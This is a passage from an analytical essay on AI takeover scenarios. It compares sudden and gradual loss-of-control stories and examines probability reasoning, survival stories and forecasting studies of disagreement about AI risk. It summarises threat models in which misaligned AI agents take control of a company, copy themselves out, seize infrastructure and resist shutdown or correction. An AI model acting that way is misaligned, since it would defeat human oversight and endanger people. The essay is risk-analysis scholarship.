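"Distinguishing AI Takeover Scenarios" (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares stories by whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what misaligned goals the systems have. The stories can also be ordered by how far the systems intend a takeover, from those that plan one to those that merely do their jobs. People can lose control suddenly even without a sudden jump in AI abilities, as in Part II of Christiano's story.

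| Story | Growth in AI ability | Loss of control | AI systems | Intent to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Explosive | Hidden, then sudden | One line, later joined by a Chinese AI | Deliberate plan |
| Christiano, Part I | Over years | Gradual, with no clear moment | Many | None needed |
| Christiano, Part II | Over years | Gradual, then usually sudden | Many | Each seeks influence, with no shared plan |
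| Critch, main story | Over years | Gradual | Many companies' systems | None needed |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Incremental | Gradual | Many | None needed |

The gradual stories require governments, companies and voters to fail for years to correct the problem, but they don't require an AI that can outwit the world in a month. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents, and much of the remedy it proposes concerns how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. In *AI 2027*, shutting down Agent-4 could save the world, but in the production web story, shutting down one company would only send its customers to a competitor.

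Clarke and Martin call alignment "hackable" if people can keep AI systems behaving well by adjusting incentives and correcting faults as they appear. If alignment is hackable, a world with many competing AI systems could stay under human control indefinitely. If the fixes only hide deeper faults, the same world could look safe for years and then fail. Even then, Clarke and Martin thought something like modern civilization might continue, and they gave even odds of human extinction in Part I.

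In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, from the moment when AI systems are visibly in charge. In a gradual story, the two might be years apart, so people could still be holding elections and passing laws after the point of no return.

### Whether people would fight back

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these stories leave out most of what societies do. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examines the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, and objects that the feedback loops in them only make matters worse. The people in these accounts adapt to AI but hardly organize against it.

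Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could change the course of events. People act on what they believe AI is doing to them, whether or not they are right. Workers who lose their jobs may form movements, while people who depend on AI companies for a living may form a bloc to defend those companies. Europe, China and the United States have different institutions, so AI will spread at a different speed in each. People may also resist AI simply because they feel it limits their freedom. He calls one possible result a "social singularity", a break in social life that people's expectations of advanced AI bring about, perhaps before the technology arrives.

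His historical examples are stronger evidence that people resist than that resistance succeeds. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, but he concedes that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. The 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on AI, is more encouraging, partly because studios still needed writers.

Critch's story, which Jedlička does not discuss, is useful for testing the objection. In the version where banks automate, regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries give in or lose importance. People ask their governments to shut the web down, but no government can find a way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. So the story contains organized resistance, countries that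 take different paths and a bloc loyal to AI.

The web survives all of this, but Critch explains why in only a few sentences. He doesn't say why the largest economies couldn't tighten their rules together, or why no government would risk the conflict earlier, when the web was weaker. Not every gradual story leaves out resistance, so Jedlička's objection fails as a general complaint. It is still a reason to think Critch's story is less likely, because the story requires resistance to fail and Critch gives little evidence that it would.

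In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues considered the objection that people would notice and coordinate, and replied that each defense is itself under pressure. Voters might use the state to protect human jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to sway the state and public opinion. They could add that differences between countries help AI spread, since a cautious country falls behind a permissive one.

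This reply is convincing about a country or company that holds back alone. It is weaker against a joint agreement among the major powers or a backlash that comes early, while a strike can still stop production. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people organize before the economy can run without them.

A backlash would not necessarily prevent a takeover. Jedlička accepts that governments might suppress it and entrench the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. In Part II of Christiano's story, a conflict between states is one of the shocks that could start the final breakdown, and a violent conflict over AI might do the same.

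### What Christiano said in November 2026

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026 and gave three public lectures in Toronto two months later. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the first, in which he said he saw a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He meant a full takeover, in which a person trying to stop the AI systems would be as helpless as one trying to stop the U.S. military.

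The following week, speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk for a single year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Even odds over three years would mean a risk of about 21 percent a year if the risk were constant, but he expects much of it to come after the first year, so the interview is consistent with the lecture.

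Besides making these forecasts, he described how a takeover might happen. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes the scenario, in which a swarm of AI agents inside a leading company gains effective control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the U.S. government. This is far closer to *AI 2027* than to Part I, which describes a slow decline with no clear moment of failure.

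Christiano had allowed for this in 2019, when he wrote that if AI progressed fast enough, his expectations would look more like the stereotype he was criticizing, with the same basic problems "just occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world". In the interview he argues that humans might be unable to control even a system that had trained entirely inside a data center. So he seems to have changed his mind mainly about speed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

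Christiano's concern about competition has changed less than the setting. In 2019, he expected countries that slowed down to fall behind. In 2026, he worried that if AI companies slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. He therefore wanted the companies to fix their security, which he thought might take six to 12 months, before improving their training algorithms any further. By his own reasoning, faster progress makes Part I less likely, because AI would have less time to spread through the economy before an uncontrollable system appeared.

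## What a single story shows about possibility and probability

In September 2026, after Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI might destroy humanity, Axios asked a general audience in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026): "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" A takeover story is the most direct answer to this kind of question. A good enough story may show that a takeover is possible, but showing that one is likely takes a different kind of argument. Most of the mistakes people make about single stories come from confusing the two.

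### From a coherent story to a possible event

The argument that a story shows takeover to be possible has three premises:

1. The story is coherent, meaning that its events don't contradict one another.
2. If a story is coherent, its events could happen.
3. The events in the story amount to an AI takeover.

If all three are true, an AI takeover could happen.

Coherence is easy to achieve on the page, because a writer can leave out whatever might cause a contradiction. Suppose a story contains the sentence "She took a compass and an unmarked ruler and drew a square with exactly the same area as the circle." It reads well, but mathematicians have known since 1882 that this is impossible. The problem would appear only if the writer had to list the steps. Takeover stories contain sentences of the same kind, such as those in which Clippy and Sable build molecular machines. Those machines may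 be feasible, but a reader can't tell from the story.

Coherence therefore shows only that a story "could happen" in the sense that its events involve no contradiction, which is worth little because a story about wizards can meet the same standard. It doesn't show that AI systems could carry out the plan with the machines, materials and time available to them, because a coherent story can contain a step that nobody can carry out. The steps may also be feasible one at a time but not together. For example, robot factories are clearly feasible, but it is much less clear that two governments could go from approving them to making a million robots a month within a year, as they do in *AI 2027*.

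The premise that the events amount to a takeover is usually safe for the sudden stories but easier to dispute for the gradual ones, in which people agree to most of the steps.

The argument works if the story is feasible as well as coherent, meaning that every necessary step is feasible and that the steps are feasible together, in that order and in that time. One such story would refute the view that a takeover can't happen, but few informed critics hold that view. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the idea that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Showing that a takeover is possible doesn't answer her objection, which is about probability.

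Refuting one story does little to rule out AI takeover by other routes. If molecular machines turned out to be impossible, Sable's last step would fail, but Agent-5 could still gain power by persuading governments.

### Whether anyone needs to know the route

Some people who expect an AI takeover think that asking exactly how it would happen misses the point. They often compare a takeover to a chess game between an amateur and Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. The amateur can't predict Carlsen's moves, since anyone who could would be just as good at chess, but we can still safely predict that the amateur will lose.

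The general argument about misaligned AI has the same form. In Swoboda and colleagues' version, people can't specify exactly what they want from an AI, and almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running and gather resources. It may then improve itself until it far surpasses people. When they try to correct it, it resists, and it plans and persuades so much better than they do that it can counter whatever they try. None of these steps involves a particular weapon or plan.

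As the chess comparison shows, one can predict the winner without predicting the moves. But people trust Carlsen to win because he has thousands of recorded games and both players start with the same pieces. A misaligned AI has no such record, and it would start with very few resources, since people control the factories, the armies and the off switches. Carlsen would lose to a decent club player if he started with only a king and two pawns. The comparison therefore doesn't show how large a disadvantage in resources superior intelligence can overcome, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

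Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reason for not caring much about the route. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they write that an ending is predictable when almost every path leads to it, so ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing than one. They sketch three other openings. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces a far more general AI. In another, progress stalls for years until someone finds a better algorithm. In the third, there is no breakthrough, and people keep patching systems that mostly work until one day the systems could win if they worked together. They add that the true future will be full of strange details that would seem absurd in fiction, so their story is "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

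A hundred such stories would be weaker evidence than they sound. If they all assume that AIs are hard to align and that intelligence brings power, they all illustrate the same argument. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less accept this, since they rest their case on the argument. They also invite doubters to write an equally detailed story, and say that optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless.

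The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption that intelligence brings power. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), they split intelligence into capability and power, and argue that "slippery concepts" like superintelligence have made it hard to think clearly. Roughly, capability is what a system can do, and power is how much it can change the world. An AI might be able to run a power grid better than any engineer and still have no access to one. dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that people who fear superintelligence think more capable models will inevitably become more powerful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation determine whether that happens.

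This distinction makes the transfer of power a separate step, which an author has to explain instead of assuming that it follows from intelligence. Takeover is still possible. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-5 gains power because governments give it power.

Dubber and Lazar (2025) make a more practical complaint in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They object that accounts of losing control, including Bostrom's and *Gradual Disempowerment*, aim to show that catastrophe is "conceivable" and don't give "action-relevant guidance". They worry that readers will conclude they can wait for clearer signs. Their own paper describes one specific danger, military AI that conducts cyber operations without human control, which leads them to propose specific measures, such as giving critical infrastructure backups that don't depend on computers.

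The route also matters because a measure that blocks one route may open another. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the most advanced models to governments and trusted parties. This might keep the models away from dangerous users, but it would also concentrate power.

How much someone needs to know about a route to AI takeover depends on where they hope to block it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* observes that work on sudden loss of control concentrates on preventing superintelligence or aligning it, and so pays less attention to concrete scenarios. Someone who wants a ban on superintelligence can reasonably do the same, because a ban would block every route that requires it. People who protect a water supply or write rules for military AI need the details.

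### A classification of fatal futures

Andrew Critch, who wrote the production web story, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman tried to answer "But how?" for every case at once. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. They begin by asking whether anyone intended to kill. If so, they ask who did, which gives five categories, each with a short story:

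| Whose intent to kill | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | Robots gain legal rights and outnumber people as consumers and voters, and farmland gives way to solar panels |
| A state's | Automated armies respond to each border violation with a larger one |
| An institution's | Robotics companies go to war with their own governments |
| An individual's or small group's | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds |
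| An AI's | AI systems take over the internet, win a war with human allies, and later use people as raw material |

An event that fits several categories goes into the first one that fits, so each event counts only once. If a killer aims at a few people and almost everyone dies, the event still counts as intentional.

Critch and Tsimerman hope that public stories will make extinction less awkward to discuss, since people may privately find it plausible and still feel odd saying so. Their categories cover every case, because either someone intended to kill or nobody did. This follows from logic alone, so it doesn't show that any given category has anything in it. The evidence for that has to come from the five stories, each of which could contain a step that nobody can carry out.

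The classification also covers a different set of events from takeover. It includes omnicide by terrorists using obedient AI, where no AI takes over, and excludes a takeover in which the AI keeps everyone alive.

### The probability of one story

To find the probability of a story, multiply the probabilities of its steps, taking each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. For three steps:

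P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

In the story of the California engineer, A might be that she notices the unrequested jobs, B might be that her manager delays, and C might be that copies of the model escape before the company acts. The probability of C should be the chance of escape given that the manager has delayed, which is presumably higher than if the manager had acted at once.

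The product of the steps' probabilities falls quickly as steps are added, even if each step is likely. Ten steps at 0.9 each give about 0.35, and ten at 0.8 give about 0.11.

For the same reason, adding a detail can never make a story more probable. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* states that a claim that several things are all true is never more likely than any one of them. If the engineer's story has a 2 percent chance of happening, and there is an even chance that her manager is two weeks from a launch when it does, the story with the launch has a 1 percent chance. Many readers feel that the version with the launch is more likely, because a launch helps explain the delay. Such a detail may teach readers something that raises their estimate of the whole story. Even then, the version with the launch can't be more likely than the version without it.

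But many details don't matter to the outcome. If only seven of the ten steps are necessary, each with a probability of 0.9, the chance of reaching the ending in roughly this way is about 0.48 instead of 0.35. This figure still excludes takeovers that don't need those seven steps.

### The probability of many routes

A low probability for one story doesn't make takeover improbable. Suppose there are 20 possible routes to a takeover, each with a 1 percent chance, and at most one of them can happen. The chance of takeover is then 20 percent, even though a skeptic would be right to say of each story that it almost certainly won't happen.

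Adding the 20 probabilities of 1 percent is correct only if no two routes can happen together. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If all 20 always happen together, it is 1 percent.

Real routes usually share causes, which can greatly change the chance that at least one works. Suppose all 20 routes need a highly capable misaligned AI, and there is a 10 percent chance that anyone builds one. If someone does, each route independently has a 10 percent chance of working. Each route still has a 1 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 10 percent × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 9 percent. Adding more routes that need such an AI can't raise the total above 10 percent, because none of them can work if no one builds it.

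Shared causes have the opposite effect in a chain of steps. If ten steps each have a 0.8 chance when considered alone and are independent, the chance of all ten is 0.11. But if they all depend on one fact, such as whether AI can become far more capable than people, then either all of them happen or none do, and the chance is 0.8. Ignoring shared causes therefore tends to make a single story look too unlikely and a long list of routes look too dangerous.

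### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should never estimate an event's probability by listing the stages it has to pass through, giving each a probability, and multiplying them. In a 2016 post, he called reaching a tiny number this way the "multiple-stage fallacy".

The main example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, which comes to about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures, his chance of passing the last two was 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, but prediction market prices implied about 75 percent.

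Yudkowsky describes three errors. When people estimate the probability of a later stage, they don't fully assume that the earlier ones have happened. If Trump has won four stages, he is a much stronger candidate than Silver thought, but that surprise is hard to imagine beforehand. People also forget that an event may not need every stage. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place. Finally, people are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100 percent, so a skeptic can make the overall probability as low as they like by adding stages.

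Yudkowsky also called an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman had multiplied the chances of many steps to judge whether cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that each figure already assumed success at the earlier steps, and that one route was much more likely than the others. He also wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter, who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, remembered the top forecasters using the method all the time. Others complained that people can use the label to dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it.

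Kaufman's side has the stronger argument. The multiplication rule is a theorem, and Yudkowsky's three errors are all in the numbers that people put into it. One failed forecast about Trump doesn't show how often people make these errors, and Silver's 2 percent might have been sensible in August 2015. Still, the errors are worth looking for in any estimate about AI. Joseph Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six premises in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, and a commenter on the report suggests that their real disagreement with him may be about the multiple-stage fallacy.

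A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book set off the same dispute. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave five reasons why misaligned AI might not kill or disempower everyone, and estimated the probability of each assuming the others had failed. The estimates were a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70 percent that ordinary training aligns them, 70 percent that better methods align them if ordinary training fails, 60 percent that people shut AI down after a near miss, and 20 percent that AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway. On these estimates, the chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent.

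Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds all three errors here. He says the argument misses some routes, such as gradual disempowerment or a single rogue system in a world of mostly aligned ones. He also objects to filling in stages with generic uncertainty. By the same method, someone could split the next century into years, give each a reasonable-sounding 99 percent chance of survival, and conclude that AI has a 63 percent chance of killing everyone. Bentham's Bulldog replied, in a passage Harms quotes, that his estimates for later stages assumed the earlier ones had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying enough.

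If ordinary training has failed to align superintelligent AI, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, so the better methods are also less likely to work. Cutting their chance of success from 70 to 40 percent would double the total from 2.6 to 5.2 percent.

### Whether disaster or survival needs more to go right

Soares argues that ruin is "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many failures would be enough to cause it. On this view, survival requires many things to go right, such as researchers solving alignment in time, the leading company being able to tell real solutions from fake ones, and governments not getting in the way. He puts the chance of ruin above 90 percent. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies the same reasoning to one step in the argument for ruin, the claim that AI that can do science and engineering would quickly outperform people.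 Such an AI could have many advantages over people, including speed and mathematical ability, and any one of them might be enough.

If survival requires a series of things to go right, multiplying their probabilities can make survival look unlikely, just as it did for the takeover story. If ten things must go right and each has a 0.9 chance, humanity survives with a probability of about 0.35.

Soares accepts that the steps are correlated, which weakens the obvious objection that he commits Yudkowsky's fallacy in reverse. He agrees that a world that solved one of these problems would probably be competent enough to solve others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the steps' probabilities. But he thinks the world has shown little competence, and cites the American government's response to COVID-19. His estimate therefore depends mostly on one judgment about competence,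 and much less on how many things have to go right.

Another objection is that he assumes an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity if it tried. If people could defeat the first few such AIs, they could make several of the mistakes he lists and still recover.

In *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, the pseudonymous writer TFD describes how small overestimates add up across a list of routes. If 20 mutually exclusive routes really have a 0.2 percent chance each and someone rounds each up to 1 percent, the total rises from 4 percent to 20 percent. TFD notes that people rarely write out this sum and simply say that the case is disjunctive, so readers can't check the individual estimates.

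### Stories in which humanity survives

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* asks which story would have to be true for humanity to survive. It starts from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of these is false, which can happen in four main ways. In a "technical plateau", the science turns out to be too hard. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. In "alignment", powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity. In "oversight", people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that would destroy humanity.

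"AI Survival Stories" argues that it is too easy for skeptics to dismiss a story of destruction as speculative. They should also have to say which story of human survival they believe, and each has difficulties. One story is that AI stops improving, but it is still improving, and a great deal of money and talent goes into improving it. Another is that countries ban dangerous AI, but they would have to agree while each has a reason to cheat. A third is that AI systems have no goals that lead them to destroy us, but they may compete with people for resources and resist their control. The last is that people oversee AI well enough to stop it, but oversight relies on fallible people and switches, and would have to work for thousands of years.

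They treat the four stories as layers of protection and multiply the chances that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table gives some of their illustrative estimates, and its middle columns show the chance that each layer saves humanity.

| Estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
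| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, and so estimates a risk 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a risk of at least 5 percent is hard to avoid. Even someone who is 80 percent sure of a plateau needs to be at least 75 percent sure that alignment or oversight would work to stay below 5 percent.

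"Destroyed" here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include outcomes where AI systems govern the world but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Those outcomes would still be AI takeovers, so on the same assumptions, the risk of takeover is higher than these figures.

Soares thinks many things must all go right for humanity to survive, whereas in their model one success out of four is enough. The model therefore needs a check for Yudkowsky's errors, since a common cause could make several layers fail at once. For example, a world too divided to agree on a ban might also be too divided to oversee AI properly. If the moderate optimist accepted this and cut the chance that oversight succeeds from 50 to 10 percent, the risk would rise from 6.25 to 11.25 percent. Adding a survival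 story they overlooked would lower the risk.

Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight relies partly on small risks adding up over a very long time. At a steady risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have only about a 5 percent chance of surviving 3,000 years. Harms's objection to splitting a century into years applies here too, because people who had overseen AI safely for a thousand years would probably be very good at it. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI to keep gaining new abilities that existing safeguards don't cover, so dangerous periods would keep returning. That might happen, but it is a claim about how AI will develop, and multiplying yearly probabilities can't support it.

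The four survival stories also call for different and sometimes conflicting actions. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safeguards and destroys humanity. The story shows only that this is possible, and they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. They admit that it is hard to estimate how much harm comes from preventing an accident that would have been a useful warning, since that depends on how often accidents lead to bans. They note that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and keep getting bigger.

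## Whether scenarios reveal the points on which people disagree

Two people who estimate the risk of AI takeover by multiplying the probabilities of each step can reach very different results because they assign different probabilities to the steps. One defense of detailed stories is that they help people identify which probabilities they disagree about. The evidence comes from two studies of what would change people's minds about AI risk and from a long exchange between the *AI 2027* team and its best-known opponents.

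### How much a question matters

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have two measures of how good a crux is, one for a single person and one for two people who disagree.

The value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects to learn about the risk from the answer. It relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero for someone who is certain either way and highest for someone at 50 percent. For a probability x, entropy is

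H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write the value of information as the fall in entropy that the person expects:

VOI = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Here p is the person's current estimate of the risk, q is the chance that the answer is yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates they would hold after a yes and after a no. The most a person can learn is H(p), which is what they would gain from finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The institute therefore also gives the value as a percentage of this maximum.

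Suppose someone puts the risk of takeover at 10 percent. They think the answer to a certain question has a 20 percent chance of being yes. A yes would raise their estimate to 30 percent, and a no would lower it to 5 percent. (The two outcomes have to average to the current estimate, and 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10.) The value of information is 0.469 − (0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286), or about 0.064 bits, which is 13.6 percent of the maximum.

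Another question might move the same person's estimate from 10 percent only to 11 or 9 percent. A yes must then have a 50 percent chance, since the two figures have to average 10 percent. This question provides about 0.0008 bits, or 0.17 percent of the maximum, so the one that could move the estimate to 30 percent is about 80 times as informative.

The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer would shrink a disagreement between two people. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure the disagreement by what each person would gain, on a standard score for forecasts, by switching to the other's estimate if the other were right. For estimates a and b, the two gains add up to

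D(a, b) = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

where the log odds of a are log(a / (1 − a)). The value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus the disagreement the two people should expect once they know the answer:

VOD = D now − [q × D after yes + (1 − q) × D after no]

The two may disagree about the chance of a yes, so q is a compromise between their figures (the geometric mean of their odds). A negative value means they should expect to disagree more.

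A question can be informative to both people without bringing them closer. Suppose the person at 10 percent is arguing with someone at 1 percent. Both think there is a 20 percent chance that the answer is yes, and the second person would move to 3 percent on a yes and 0.5 percent on a no. Both would learn a good deal from the answer, but their expected disagreement would grow by about 5 percent.

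*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent, and Bob, who puts it at 40 percent. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so finding out would remove more than 99 percent of their disagreement. Ideally, a takeover story would reveal questions like this one, where two readers agree on what follows from a step and disagree only about whether the step will happen.

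### Asking experts for better questions

The institute's Conditional Trees study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, came close to asking experts for stories. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then usually described one plausible path of growing danger, naming for each of three dates an event that would greatly raise their estimate and had at least a 10 percent chance of happening. The researchers offered $1,000 for the best questions and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with precise rules for settling them.

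Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of the risk. The researchers compared 13 of the questions from the interviews with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). Among those due later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

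The best question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI that met an ineffectual response, had 6.3 percent of the maximum value. Another, about whether AI systems would by 2030 do something like freeze the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's people for over a year, had 3.6 percent. The best question from the platforms, about solving superintelligence alignment, had 0.28 percent.

The ninefold gain is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody wrote the platform questions to predict extinction. It also comes from only eight raters, who reported what they thought would change their minds. But the result suggests that people can learn more about the risk from events on an imagined path to catastrophe than from the AI events that attract the most forecasts.

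CruxBench tests questions against actual changes in belief. Dai and colleagues had eight AI models write one crux for each of 293 questions on a prediction market, then checked how far the market price moved when the crux was settled. The best models tested, from early 2026, did only slightly better than picking moments at random. One could grade the events in a takeover story the same way, but this would need an active market on human extinction, and anyone who bet on extinction could never collect their winnings.

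### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk and asked them to look for cruxes. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025 as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates". The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarize the other's view. The participants and the study's researchers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them.

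Neither the skeptics nor the concerned group changed their views much. The skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a permanent collapse) rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had responded more to AI after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why views changed so little, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

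*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in an earlier tournament also did not materially change the views of either specialists or superforecasters. Researchers fairly often keep their views after such exchanges. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents. About 34 percent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

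The table gives the value of some of the questions to the median member of each group, as a percentage of the maximum. All the questions in the table concern events by 2030.

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Will major powers be at war with each other? | 2.04% | 0% |
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
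| Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will AI solve novel math problems? | 0.29% | 0% |
| Will U.S. economic growth average at least 4%? | 0% | 0% |

The best question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is evidence about whom they trust, but it doesn't help anyone find out what those people ought to believe. The question about AI copying itself was the best at narrowing the disagreement. Its answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

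Dramatic events were often poor cruxes. Two AI disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first, would raise the median skeptic's estimate about thirteenfold, to 1.3 percent. But the skeptics gave such disasters only about a 0.2 percent chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from waiting to see whether they happened. The most frightening scenes in takeover stories are probably poor cruxes for the same reason. A skeptic would change their mind if one happened, but doesn't expect it to, and would learn little if it hadn't happened by 2030.

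Most of the disagreement was about later events. Both groups thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450 (both dates are medians). Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

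These are close to the steps that the sudden takeover stories share, so the stories address the right steps. But most of them describe people failing to stop the AI without arguing that this would happen, and it is one of the steps that skeptics most need an argument for.

Neither of the institute's studies tested whether reading or writing a story helps people find cruxes, though participants mentioned stories in passing. When asked for the skeptics' best arguments, one concerned participant listed the lack of a very concrete story in which everybody dies, and another listed the point that a story is a poor basis for a probability. Both points could be true, but they suggest that a better story would persuade only some skeptics. In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute leaves for future research the question of how much different "stories" of AI going well or badly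 matter within each group.

### *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity and the internet did, through gradual adoption. That July, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop held by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Over two days, they tried but failed to find near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. They were all "quite surprised" by this, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the two teams published with Carlini in Asterisk in November 2025.

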